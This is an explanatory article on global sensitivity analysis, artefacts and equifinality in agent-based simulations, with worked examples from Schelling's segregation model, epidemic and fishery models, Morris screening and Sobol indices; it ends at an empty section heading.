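# Global sensitivity analysis and equifinality in agent-based simulation results

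## What an agent-based result claims and how it can be wrong

An agent-based model simulates individual agents, such as households, firms, drivers or fishing boats, whose interactions produce a collective outcome. Each agent follows stated rules and responds to the part of its surroundings it observes, and no central authority directs them all. Researchers have built such models of epidemics, traffic jams, wartime alliances and the sizes of firms, and they now build them to predict what populations of AI agents will do when they set prices or share a resource.

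A behaviour rule specifies what an agent does in response to what it observes. A macro pattern is a regularity at the level of the population, such as segregation, high prices or the collapse of a fishery. Agent-based models are interesting largely because their rules often produce patterns that no agent aims at and the modeller did not foresee. But when nobody can see by inspection how the rules lead to the pattern, it is easy to credit the pattern to the wrong rule, or to mistake a rule that could have produced it for the rule that did.

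### Schelling's segregation model

*Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) presents one of the first agent-based models, which needed no computer. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much separation between two groups could arise from individual choices alone. He placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. A counter's neighbourhood was the eight squares around it. Under the behaviour rule, a counter was discontented if fewer than half its neighbours were of its own kind, and it moved to the nearest vacant square where at least half would be. Schelling moved the discontented counters one at a time, including those that earlier moves had made discontented, until none remained.

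In the random scatter, the two kinds had on average 53% and 46% of their neighbours like themselves, and 43 counters failed the condition. When the moving stopped, the averages had risen to about 83% and 80%, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54, about 40% of the population. The separation comes from the movement. A counter that leaves deprives others of its kind of a like neighbour, and it may put the other kind in the minority where it arrives. The condition alone did not force this outcome, because on a full board a regular alternation of the two kinds would give every counter an even mix.

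An input is anything the modeller sets before a run. Here the inputs include the share of like neighbours that a counter requires, the size of the neighbourhood, the movement rule and the order in which counters move. The output is the number that supports the claim, such as the average share of like neighbours. A replicate is a repeated run with the same inputs but a different random seed, the number from which a computer generates chance events. Schelling used a table of random digits to produce his replicates. In a simpler version with about 70 symbols along a line, one sequence of digits gave about five clusters averaging 14 members, and another gave seven or eight clusters of 9 or 10.

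Schelling also varied some of the inputs. When both kinds demanded about one-third like neighbours, the final ratio of like to unlike neighbours stayed below 1.5 to one; at a demand of one-half it was four to one or higher. He also changed the order of moves. The 40% without unlike neighbours came from working outwards from the centre of the board. When he worked from the upper left corner with the same starting position, the figure was two-thirds. He judged that the order strongly affects the particular outcome but hardly affects its character. That is fair if the claim is that marked segregation appears, but changing the order would be enough to overturn a claim that four in ten people end up with no contact with the other group. A result is robust if it persists across a stated range of inputs and rules, so its robustness depends on exactly what is being claimed. Schelling worked by hand,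 on few boards, and warned that his samples were too small for serious generalisation.

### What a successful run shows

The standard account of what such a model explains comes from Joshua Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*. To explain how a pattern arises, on this account, one has to place a population of agents in an environment, let them interact by simple local rules, and see the pattern form. Showing that a pattern would persist once in place is not enough. Epstein compressed this into a motto, "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", and wrote it in logical notation as

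∀x (¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

which reads: for every pattern x, if nobody has generated x, nobody has explained how x came about. The implication runs one way only. Rules that generate the pattern are a candidate explanation, and possibly a poor one. Epstein's illustration is a mathematical procedure, Barnsley's fern, that draws a very convincing spleenwort by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of the root, then more of the tip. The picture is right and no fern has ever grown that way.

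A run that ends in the pattern proves that the rules suffice to produce it. Epstein takes "proves" literally, because every run is a deduction from the program, even one with chance events, since a computer generates its random numbers by a fixed procedure. But the run doesn't prove that these rules are necessary, because other rules might produce the same pattern, and it provides no information about what people actually do.

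Schelling's paper shows that segregation does not require agents who object to being outnumbered. In one variant, he dropped the demand for a proportion of like neighbours. Each counter instead wanted three like neighbours among the eight surrounding squares and treated an unlike neighbour the same as an empty square. These agents sought like neighbours without avoiding unlike ones, yet they ended with just over 75% like neighbours, and 38% had no unlike neighbour, close to the 40% on the earlier board. A reader who saw only the two finished boards could not tell which population had objected to being outnumbered. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the aggregate pattern.

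Schelling was careful about whether the rule operates in the world. He left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he allowed that his own mechanism might rank third behind them on grounds of civil rights and social equity. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a notebook page, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America began. That denial is a claim about history, so running the model again could not support or refute it.

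Failure to generate a pattern can be more informative than success. Epstein describes a project that simulated the Anasazi households of Long House Valley in Arizona from 800 to 1300, using a year-by-year reconstruction of the valley's water, soil and drought. Rules based on subsistence alone reproduced a steep fall in population around 1300, but some households always stayed, whereas the real valley emptied. One interpretation is that the land could still have fed people and that something institutional or cultural made them leave. However, Epstein (2006) notes in a footnote to the reprint of the same essay that when a model fails, it is hard to tell whether the agents' rules or some auxiliary condition caused the failure.

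### Error, artefact and equifinality

A successful run shows that the entire program, including its grid, update order and random-number generator, is sufficient to produce the result, but the author's claim usually concerns only two or three rules. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) describe how the claim and the program can differ.

Galán and colleagues define an error as a mismatch between what the developer thinks the model is and what it is. A programmer who means to loop through all the agents but writes code that loops through only some of them has made an error. Assuming exact arithmetic is also an error on a machine that rounds, where 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 can come out slightly below zero. Finding an error therefore requires knowing what the developer intended as well as reading the code. This makes published models hard to check.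 Galán and colleagues observe that a paper usually describes a formal model, while the results come from a programmed approximation to it.

An artefact can occur in a program that does exactly what its developer intended. Galán and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into core ones, which the developer believes are important for the model's purpose, and accessory ones, which are there because the program will not run without some choice. An artefact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the developer believes is irrelevant. In their example, the developer needs some grid and chooses square cells, supposing that the shape does not matter, but the result disappears when the cells are hexagonal. The developer has attributed the result to the wrong part of the program.

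An artefact therefore stops being one once it is discovered. A modeller who reports that a pattern appears on square grids but not on hexagonal ones has made a correct statement, though perhaps a less interesting one than the original. Modellers also need to separate core assumptions from accessory ones before they can look for artefacts, and they do not always agree on which are which. For example, later modellers have disputed how much of the segregation in Schelling's model depends on his movement rule.

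Equifinality means that different rules or parameter values reproduce the same macro pattern, as on Schelling's two boards. It can remain even after the modeller has removed every error and artefact, when the code is right and the modeller has correctly identified which rules produce the pattern in the model.

The term "equifinality" came to modelling from biology. In *General System Theory*, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968) contrasted closed systems, whose final state depends strictly on their initial state, with open systems such as living organisms, which exchange matter with their surroundings and can reach the same final state from different initial states and by different routes. In his example, a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two fused eggs. The embryologist Hans Driesch had concluded from such experiments that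 a soul-like force must guide development. Von Bertalanffy replied that any open system that settles into a steady state must behave this way, so the results don't require an exception to the laws of physics.

Keith Beven's *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (2005) traces the later history of the term "equifinality". Geomorphologists used it for similar landforms that may have arisen through quite different processes, and Beven brought it into environmental modelling in 1993. In his field, hydrology, modellers typically adjust the parameters of a rainfall model until it matches the measured flow of a river. When researchers tried very many parameter sets instead of stopping at the best one, they commonly found acceptable fits scattered widely across the range of parameter values.

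Von Bertalanffy used equifinality to describe a property of the organism, which really can develop along several routes. Beven uses it to describe a relation between models and data. The river behaved in only one way, but the measurements are too few and too rough to determine which of the models describes it. He expects the problem to grow as models improve, because modellers add parameters to represent new hypotheses about processes, and usually nobody collects the extra data needed to fix their values. Agent-based models face the same problem, since each added behaviour rule tends to bring its own parameters.

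*Validation and Equifinality* (2019), a chapter on environmental models, explains that models that fit the existing observations may still make different predictions once conditions change. They may therefore predict different effects for a policy, since a policy changes conditions.

### Two epidemics with one curve

Suppose an infection spreads through a large population in which each agent meets different people every day. Let c be the number of contacts an agent has per day and p the chance that a contact between an infected and a susceptible agent passes on the infection. While almost everyone is still susceptible, an infected agent infects c × p others per day. Let infected agents recover at a rate of 0.2 a day, so that an infection lasts five days on average. The reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects at the start of an outbreak, is then

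R = (c × p) / 0.2

In one model, agents have ten contacts a day, each with a 0.03 chance of transmission. In another, they have three contacts a day, each with a 0.10 chance. Contacts and chance multiply to 0.3 in both models, so both have a reproduction number of 1.5.

The agreement extends to the whole course of the epidemic. With S agents susceptible and I infected in a population of N, the number infected changes each day by about

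c × p × S × I / N − 0.2 × I

and here too c and p enter only as a product. In both models cases at first double about every seven days, some 6% of the population is infected at the peak, and about 58% has caught the disease by the end. Individual replicates scatter around this curve, particularly while cases are few, but the average is the same. More precise case counts would not help anybody to choose between the models.

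If a government limits everyone to five contacts a day, the daily rate in the ten-contact model falls to 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 and the reproduction number to 0.75. If the limit comes in early, the outbreak halves about every fourteen days and dies out. In the three-contact model everyone is already below the limit, so the reproduction number stays at 1.5. Two modellers could each match the recorded epidemic, test the limit honestly and reach opposite conclusions about whether it works, even if their code has no errors and they both understand what drives the epidemic in their own model. They disagree because they assume different numbers of daily contacts, which the case counts can't determine but a survey could measure directly.

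The match depends on agents meeting new people each day, which a modeller might well regard as an accessory assumption. If they met the same partners every day, an infected agent with three contacts would soon have nobody left to infect, and the two curves would separate. It is therefore sensible to check whether a result is an artefact of such an assumption before looking for rival explanations.

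A modeller first checks the code, decides which output to study, lists the assumptions and measures how much replicate runs differ by chance. The modeller then runs a global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together and divides the variation in the output among them, and tries replacing the behaviour rules. If the result still holds, the modeller looks for rival rule sets that reproduce the observed pattern about as well as the original, and then for evidence that can distinguish between them.

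## Preparing the test: outputs, assumptions and random variation

### Turning the claim into an output

The claim "uncontrolled fishing destroys the fishery" is too vague to test in a simulation until the modeller states what to measure, over what period and against what threshold. A testable version is that the stock falls below 5% of its starting size within 100 rounds in more than half the replicates. The output is then the share of replicates with such a fall.

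Two equally reasonable outputs can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that under one fishing rule 60% of replicates end with no fish and 40% with a stock of 90, while under another rule every replicate ends with a stock of 30. The first rule is worse if the output is the share of replicates that collapse (60% against 0%), but better if it is the average final stock (36 against 30), even though no replicate under that rule ends near 36. The conclusion can also depend on the time window. If 20% of replicates collapse by round 100 and 95% by round 300, the claim that most replicates collapse is true only over the longer period.

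Early rounds can distort a test of how a system behaves once it has settled down, so modellers discard them as a warm-up period. *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models* (Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin, 2025) includes the length of the warm-up, and how long to run the model afterwards, among the practical questions that modellers have to answer. A test of whether a system collapses within 100 rounds should keep the early rounds, because the collapses may happen in them.

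An output can also be undefined in some runs. Kimpton, Challenor and Salter (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models*, use a simple model of wolves and sheep in which the output is the time until the wolves die out. At some settings, typically when sheep breed fast and wolves slowly, the wolves are still alive when the run ends, so no time is recorded. Kimpton and her colleagues therefore first estimated the settings at which extinction occurs, and modelled its timing only there. Averaging only the recorded times can be badly misleading. If wolves survive in nine runs out of ten and die out at step 40 in the tenth, the average is 40 steps, which wrongly suggests that wolves usually die out at that setting. A reader can spot this when the average uses fewer runs than the modeller made.

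Modellers may also be tempted to pick the threshold after seeing the results. A conclusion that depends on such a choice will often change if the threshold moves slightly, for example from 5% to 10% of the stock, so they should report the result at neighbouring thresholds too.

### Listing the assumptions

The next step is to list everything the program assumes. In *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) divide most assumptions into parameters, quantities set outside the run, and procedures, the steps the program follows, such as the agents' behaviour rules and the method of setting up the initial population. They leave a model's general principles out of the analysis because, they argue, changing them would produce a different model, though they admit that the distinction is not always clear.

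One way to avoid missing anything is to follow an agent through a round. Shoukat and Moghadas (2020), in *Agent-Based Modelling*, describe each agent's activity as a cycle of perception, decision and action, which takes place in an environment such as a grid or a network. A separate part of the program, the simulator, executes the cycle again and again. Each of these involves choices, and for a simple fishery the list might begin like this:

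| Kind of assumption | In the fishery model | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Each boat catches 5% of the fish it finds | 2% to 10% |
| Behaviour rule | Boats always catch the same share | Boats copy whoever caught most last round |
| Update order | All boats fish at the same moment | Boats fish one after another |
| Network | Captains have no contact with each other | Captains know the catches of others in their harbour |
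| Initial state | The stock starts at its maximum | The stock starts at half its maximum |
| Stopping time | 100 rounds | 300 rounds |

Update order is easy to overlook because it may appear only in how a loop runs. For example, a fishery model might have 12 boats that each catch 5% of the fish they find, with the remaining stock doubling between rounds up to a maximum of 100. If all the boats fish at the same moment, each finds 100 fish and takes 5. That leaves 40, which double to 80. The stock keeps falling by a fifth every round and is below 5 after 14 rounds. If the boats fish in turn, each takes 5% of what the previous boats left, so the stock after fishing is 100 × 0.95¹², or about 54. Doubling returns it to the maximum, so the fishery lasts forever. A modeller who treats the order as a programming detail would attribute the collapse to the size of the fleet.

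In practice, few modellers test the whole list. Borgonovo and colleagues found that most vary only some parameters, which they choose without a formal procedure and usually vary one at a time. They also cite a survey of two modelling journals in which at least 76% of the papers from 2009 and 2010 contained no serious sensitivity analysis. Papers with this omission usually list parameter values but don't describe the order of events, so a second programmer who builds the model from the paper has to guess the order and may get a different result.

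### Choosing ranges and distributions

Each parameter needs a range of values and a distribution, which determines how often the analysis draws each value. Both should represent what the modeller knows from measurements, earlier studies or expert opinion. If nothing favours one value over another, modellers usually choose a uniform distribution, in which all values in the range are equally likely.

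A global sensitivity analysis assigns each input a share of the variation in the output, and that share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs as well as on the model. In the fishery where all boats fish at once, the stock collapses whenever there are more than ten boats. If the analysis varies the fleet from 11 to 15 boats, the stock collapses in every run, so the number of boats appears to have no effect. With a range of 5 to 15, the number of boats determines whether the stock collapses.

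The same thing happens without a threshold. Suppose that each percentage point added to the fish's growth rate delays collapse by two rounds, each percentage point added to the catch rate hastens it by two rounds, and nothing else matters. The variance of a uniform distribution of width w is

w² / 12

so if both rates vary independently over a range ten points wide, each accounts for half the variance in the time to collapse. If the modeller then decides that the catch rate could lie anywhere in a range 30 points wide, its share rises to 900 / (900 + 100), or 90%. The fishery works exactly as before. A sentence such as "catch rate accounts for 90% of the variance" therefore means little unless the range accompanies it.

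Kimpton and colleagues let the reproduction rates of both sheep and wolves vary from 0 to 1. They fixed the starting numbers at 100 sheep and 50 wolves to make the example easy to draw, so their results cannot show whether those numbers matter. When the wolves died out, it usually took about 100 to 200 steps, but it took longer when both rates were low or when the sheep's rate was near 0.25. If the analysis had covered only rates above 0.5, neither rate would have seemed to matter much.

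Many modellers instead vary every parameter by 10% either side of its default, but a 10% change means very different things for different parameters. If a bird has a 0.98 chance of surviving each month, its chance of surviving a year is about 78%. Reducing the monthly figure by 10% cuts the yearly chance to 22%, and raising it by 10% gives a probability above one, which the program has to cap at one, so the bird never dies. Survival will almost certainly dominate such an analysis, because no other parameter has had so wide a range in biological terms. Identical percentage ranges throughout a paper are a reason to suspect this problem. If two inputs are correlated in reality, drawing them independently can also fill the analysis with combinations that never occur.

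### Deciding how many replicates to run

The modeller must know how much replicates differ by chance before crediting a difference to an input. One procedure for setting the number of replicates uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the output divided by its mean:

c = σ / μ

The modeller calculates c from larger and larger sets of runs until c stops changing by more than a chosen amount. If sets of 10, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 runs give values of 0.42, 0.28, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.21, and the chosen amount is 0.01, then 1,000 runs are enough. If there are several outputs, the modeller uses the number of runs needed by the output whose c takes longest to settle. The procedure works poorly when the mean is close to zero, because c is then very large and small changes in the mean change it a lot.

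A stable coefficient of variation, c, means that the modeller has a good estimate of how much the runs vary, but it does not determine how precise an answer the claim requires. With n replicates, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 1.96 × c / √n either side of it, as a fraction of the mean. If c is 0.21, 1,000 runs estimate the mean to within 1.3%, while 68 runs are enough to estimate it to within 5%. It is often more sensible to choose the width of the interval first and estimate c from a trial set of runs.

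For a yes-or-no output such as collapse, the interval depends on the probability p of a collapse, and extends either side of the estimate by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p near 0.5, 100 replicates give an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points, and 1,000 give about 3. If 56 out of 100 runs collapse, the interval is roughly 46% to 66%, which is too wide to support a claim that most runs collapse. With 560 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to 53% to 59%, which does support the claim. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs, so an interval of plus or minus 1 percentage point takes about 9,600. The formula fails when p is near zero or one. After 100 runs without a collapse, it gives an interval of zero width, although a collapse probability of up to about 3% is also compatible with that result.

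The amount of random variation can depend on the inputs. Kimpton and colleagues began with 30 combinations of the two reproduction rates and ran each one ten times. They chose the combinations with a Latin hypercube, which divides each input's range into equal intervals and samples every interval once. The time to extinction varied far more between replicates when both rates were low. They then extended the design in 20 steps, each adding either a new combination or another replicate of an old one, whichever would most reduce the expected error of their predictions. The extra replicates were added where both rates were low. A modeller who checks the random variation only at the default settings may therefore have too few replicates where the model is least predictable. If so, repeating the analysis with new random seeds will change the ranking of the inputs.

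### Effect sizes and significance tests

In a significance test, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if two settings had exactly the same average output. In a field experiment, where observations are hard to collect, a small p-value is useful evidence that the difference is not just chance. A simulation is usually easy to run again, so its p-value depends largely on how many runs the modeller chooses to do.

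Suppose the fishery collapses in 50% of runs under one rule and 51% under another. The p-value for this one-percentage-point difference is about 0.65 with 1,000 runs of each rule, just below the conventional significance limit of 0.05 with 20,000, and below 0.00001 with 100,000. The difference was never likely to be exactly zero, since the modeller had changed the program between the two sets of runs.

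White, Rassweiler and colleagues argue against significance tests in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*. Troitzsch, in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, argues that the size of an effect matters much more than its existence, and that modellers should describe the whole distribution of outcomes. When the output has a natural unit, the clearest way to report the effect size is to give the difference in that unit with an interval, such as "one percentage point more collapses, plus or minus 0.4". When it doesn't, modellers can divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of the runs. If a paper gives only p-values, readers can't tell how large the effects are.

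With too few runs, a study can easily miss a real effect. Secchi and Seri reviewed agent-based studies of organisations and found that most had too little statistical power (the probability of detecting a real effect), while some had more than they needed. They recommend a power of at least 0.95 at the 0.01 significance level. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation then takes about 145 runs of each setting, compared with 64 for the more usual power of 0.8 at the 0.05 level. The calculation is useful even to a modeller who never reports p-values, because it requires deciding in advance how small a difference would matter.

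### Screening out inert inputs

A model may have dozens of inputs, and measuring each one's share of the variance takes a great many runs. Screening is a cheaper first pass that identifies the inputs with almost no effect, so that the modeller can fix them at their defaults. The standard method comes from Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. After rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1, the modeller picks a random starting point x, runs the model, moves one input by a fixed step Δ, and runs it again. The elementary effect of input i is the change in the output f divided by the step:

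EEᵢ(x) = [f(x + Δeᵢ) − f(x)] / Δ

where eᵢ indicates that only input i moves. The modeller then moves a second input from the new point, without putting the first one back, and continues until every input has moved once. With k inputs this path takes k + 1 runs, and R paths from different starting points take R(k + 1). Because the paths begin all over the input space, the method measures each input's effect against many backgrounds, whereas an ordinary one-factor-at-a-time analysis keeps the others at their defaults.

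Each input now has R elementary effects, which the modeller summarises by their mean μ, the mean of their absolute values μ*, and their standard deviation σ. An input with a small μ* has little influence. A large σ means that the input's effect varies across the input space, either because the output responds nonlinearly to that input or because the effect depends on the values of other inputs. The method cannot distinguish between these two causes.

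Using μ instead of μ* can eliminate an important input. Suppose fishing effort x runs from 0 to 1 and the total catch is 4x(1 − x), so that both too little fishing and too much produce a poor catch. With a step of 2/3, moving from 0 to 2/3 gives an elementary effect of +4/3, and moving from 1/3 to 1 gives −4/3. If both moves are equally common, μ is zero while μ* is 4/3. An input with μ near zero and a large μ* should therefore stay in the analysis. Pujol, in *morris {sensitivity}*, the documentation of a program for the method, also warns against leaving inputs on scales of different magnitude. The ranking then partly reflects the units, and it can change if somebody measures an input in kilograms instead of tonnes.

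Morris used only three or four paths in his examples. According to *Procedure*, a documentation page for the statistical software mogp-emulator, later authors mention 10 to 50, and fewer than 10 would be unwise with more than about ten inputs. Morris designed the method for deterministic models, for which a test with 12 inputs and 10 paths requires 130 runs. An agent-based model needs replicates at every point, and 100 replicates per point would bring the total to 13,000 runs.

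Even then, chance alone will make inert inputs look slightly active, because μ* averages absolute values and so upward and downward errors don't cancel. If the output is the share of runs that collapse, and that share is near one-half, an input with no effect will have a μ* of about 0.085 with 100 replicates and a step of 2/3. A simple precaution is to add a dummy input that the program never uses. Any real input whose μ* is no larger than the dummy's is indistinguishable from noise at that number of replicates.

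An input that fails this test is inert only for the chosen output and range, so a modeller who changes either should screen again. The modeller can screen a choice between two behaviour rules as an input with the values 0 and 1. With three or more rules in no natural order, a step of size Δ has no meaning, and the modeller has to test the rules separately.

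## Computing variance-based sensitivity indices

Once screening has shortened the list of inputs, a variance-based analysis can measure how much of the variation in the output each remaining input causes. The modeller draws values for all the inputs at random from their distributions and runs the model with each set of values.

### The two indices

Let y be the output and xᵢ one of the k inputs. If the modeller holds xᵢ at one value and lets the others vary, the output has a mean E(y | xᵢ) and a variance V(y | xᵢ), which usually depend on the value chosen. The distance of a run from the overall mean is then the sum of two parts, the distance from the run to E(y | xᵢ) and the distance from E(y | xᵢ) to the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over all runs gives the variance of y. The cross term vanishes, because the first part averages zero at every value of xᵢ, and the result is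 the law of total variance:

V(y) = V[E(y | xᵢ)] + E[V(y | xᵢ)]

The last term is the variance that would be left, on average, if somebody found out the true value of xᵢ. The other term is therefore the variance that this knowledge would remove. Dividing it by the total gives the first-order index:

Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

In *sensobol*, a paper about a program for these calculations, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) picture Sᵢ by plotting the output of many random runs against xᵢ, dividing the horizontal axis into narrow bins, and marking the mean output in each bin. The more these means vary from bin to bin, the larger the index.

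The same law also applies to all the inputs except xᵢ, taken together and written x₋ᵢ. The variance left when all of those are known, as a share of the total, is the total-order index:

Tᵢ = E[V(y | x₋ᵢ)] / V(y)

Tᵢ includes the effect of xᵢ by itself and all its interactions with other inputs. Two inputs interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Measuring every interaction separately quickly becomes impractical, since a model with ten inputs has 1,023 separate effects and interactions. Tᵢ combines all those that involve xᵢ into one number.

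The first-order index helps to decide which input to learn about first. If a modeller can make only one survey or field measurement, measuring the input with the largest Sᵢ should reduce the variance most on average. The total-order index identifies inputs that can be fixed without loss. If Tᵢ is zero, changing xᵢ within its range never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. Even if Tᵢ is small, the loss may be noticeable. Replacing xᵢ with another random value from its range changes the output by a root-mean-square amount of √(2Tᵢ) standard deviations, or 14% of a standard deviation when Tᵢ is 0.01. Fonoberov, Fonoberova and Mezic (2013), in *Global sensitivity/uncertainty analysis for agent-based models*, used sensitivity analysis in this way to simplify an agent-based model of a society.

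### An example by hand

Suppose y = x₁ + 3x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Each input then has mean zero and variance 1/3. The first term of y contributes a variance of 1/3, and the second contributes 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, so V(y) is 4/3.

If only x₁ is known, the mean of y is x₁, because the product averages zero. The variance of that mean is 1/3, so S₁ = (1/3) / (4/3) = 0.25. If only x₂ is known, the mean of y is zero for every value of x₂, since x₃ is as likely to be positive as negative. S₂ is therefore zero, and so is S₃ by the same argument.

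For the total-order indices, suppose first that x₂ and x₃ are known. The remaining variance is that of x₁, which is 1/3, so T₁ = 0.25. If x₁ and x₃ are known instead, the remaining variance is 9x₃² × 1/3, which averages 1 over all values of x₃, so T₂ = 0.75. T₃ is the same.

| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.75 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.75 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.25, and the remaining 0.75 comes from the interaction between x₂ and x₃. The total-order indices add up to 1.75, because this interaction is included in the indices of both inputs. First-order indices add up to one only when the model has no interactions.

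The first-order index measures the average reduction in variance from learning x₂, taken over the values x₂ might have. It can therefore be zero even when learning a particular value would change the variance. If x₂ is 0, the variance falls from 4/3 to 1/3, and if x₂ is 1, it rises to 10/3.

A one-factor-at-a-time analysis with all defaults at zero would miss three-quarters of the variance. Moving either x₂ or x₃ while the other stays at zero leaves y at zero, so the modeller would conclude that neither input has any effect. With the same model and ranges but defaults of 0.5, moving x₂ across its range changes y by 3 and moving x₁ changes it by only 2, so x₂ now ranks above x₁.

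Puy and Lo Piano give a less artificial example, a model in which a population grows towards a ceiling. The uncertain inputs are the growth rate, the ceiling and the initial population. After about 20 time steps, the growth rate has a first-order index of only 0.03 but a total-order index of 0.76. Its interaction with the initial population accounts for about 67% of the variance. At growth rates above about 2, the population overshoots its ceiling and begins to oscillate.

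Both indices require independent inputs. Suppose that x₂ and x₃ in the example always took the same value, so that y = x₁ + 3x₂². Knowing either x₂ or x₃ would then remove 71% of the variance, so the first-order indices would add up to more than one. The total-order index of x₂ would be zero, because anybody who knew x₃ would already know x₂. A modeller who therefore fixed x₂ while x₃ still varied would end up with a very different model. The usual remedy is to treat correlated inputs as a single group with one index, but their individual effects can then no longer be separated.

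### How often modellers vary one factor at a time

In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. They took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields and kept 280 after removing overlaps and unsuitable papers. Of these, 41% contained a global sensitivity analysis, 34% varied one factor at a time, and 25% used an unclear method or contained no sensitivity analysis.

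The share of papers that failed to explore the inputs properly is 42% in the abstract but 34% in the results. The 42% probably comes from the preprint that Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) posted under the same title. Its table of fields adds up to 215 one-factor-at-a-time analyses and 297 global ones, so 42% are one-factor-at-a-time. These totals leave out the unclear cases and count a paper once for each field it belongs to.

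One-factor-at-a-time analysis is adequate for a linear model, in which an input has the same effect everywhere, but Saltelli and colleagues could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% of the papers. They also counted Morris screening and even scatterplots of random runs as "global", so the share of papers with variance-based indices must be lower than 41%. The sample favours older articles, which have had longer to collect citations, and it does not isolate agent-based models.

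The same survey includes a geometrical argument that a one-factor-at-a-time analysis covers little of the input space. With three inputs rescaled to form a cube, all the runs lie inside the sphere that touches the cube's faces, and this sphere fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. An interaction such as 3x₂x₃ has its greatest effect in the corners outside the sphere, where several inputs are extreme together.

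Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the practice persists. Its results are easy to interpret because only one thing changes between runs. A global analysis also runs the model in unfamiliar settings where it is more likely to crash, though this makes it a good way to find programming errors. Some modellers may dislike the result of a global analysis, because varying all the inputs over ranges that reflect their real uncertainty can produce outputs too widely spread to support any decision.

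### Estimating the indices from runs

For most simulations nobody can work out the indices by hand. Estimating them directly from the definitions would require many runs at each value of each input. The standard procedure avoids this by reusing runs:

1. Generate two independent matrices, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input. Each row is a complete setting of the inputs, drawn from their distributions.
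2. For each input i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call the new matrix Cᵢ.
3. Run the model at every row of A, of B and of each Cᵢ. With k inputs this takes N(k + 2) runs.
4. Estimate V(y) from the runs of A and B, then calculate the two indices for each input.

Writing f(A)ᵥ for the output at row v of A, the usual estimators are

Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σᵥ f(B)ᵥ [f(Cᵢ)ᵥ − f(A)ᵥ] / V(y)

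Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σᵥ [f(A)ᵥ − f(Cᵢ)ᵥ]² / V(y)

The first comes from a 2010 paper by Saltelli and others, and the second from Michiel Jansen's 1999 work. Puy and colleagues' program uses this pair by default, along with quasi-random numbers, which cover the input space more evenly than ordinary random ones.

Jansen's estimator works because corresponding rows of A and Cᵢ differ only in xᵢ. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws from any distribution equals that distribution's variance, so here it equals the variance that xᵢ causes when everything else is fixed. In the first-order estimator, corresponding rows of B and Cᵢ share only xᵢ, so any correlation between their outputs comes from xᵢ. Subtracting f(A) removes the overall mean's contribution to the product.

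In one row of the worked example, A is (0.5, 0.4, −0.6) and B is (−0.2, −0.8, 0.5), so C₂ is (0.5, −0.8, −0.6). The outputs are −0.22 for A, −1.40 for B and 1.94 for C₂. This row contributes (−0.22 − 1.94)² / 2 = 2.33 to the average in the numerator of T₂, which should approach 1 over many rows. It contributes −1.40 × 2.16 = −3.02 to the average for S₂, which should approach zero.

Since individual contributions can be negative, the estimated first-order index can be too. In this example, the estimate of S₂ has a standard error of about 0.044 when N is 1,000 and the rows are ordinary random draws. About half of such analyses would produce a negative value, and values as low as −0.08 would not be unusual. A slightly negative estimate usually means that the index is too close to zero to measure at that sample size, while a strongly negative one means that N is too small or the code is wrong.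 Jansen's formula for Tᵢ cannot go below zero because it averages squares. In theory, an input's true total-order index is never smaller than its first-order index, but sampling error can reverse the order of the estimates, as *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out.

Modellers estimate the error in the indices with a bootstrap, which requires no new runs. They draw N row numbers at random with replacement, take the same rows from every matrix, and recalculate the indices. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Puy and colleagues bootstrapped the indices for a standard test function with eight inputs, using 10,240 runs. The first-order index of the most important input was 0.72, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.85, and its total-order index was 0.80, with an interval from 0.73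 to 0.87. Because these intervals overlap, they don't establish whether the input interacts with others, though the function's formula shows that it does. Bootstrapping the difference Tᵢ − Sᵢ directly is better, because both estimates come from the same runs and their errors may partly cancel.

The number of runs grows with the number of inputs. With N at 1,000, three inputs take 5,000 runs and 12 inputs take 14,000. If each setting needs 100 replicates, the 12 inputs take 1.4 million runs, compared with 13,000 for a Morris screening of the same inputs. At one second per run, 1.4 million runs take 16 days on a single processor. Estimating only first-order indices can take far fewer runs. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) describes a design that estimates all of them from two sets of runs, however many inputs there are. In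 the worked example, however, first-order indices alone would show the modeller one influential input and two apparent zeros.

### Which total-order estimator to use

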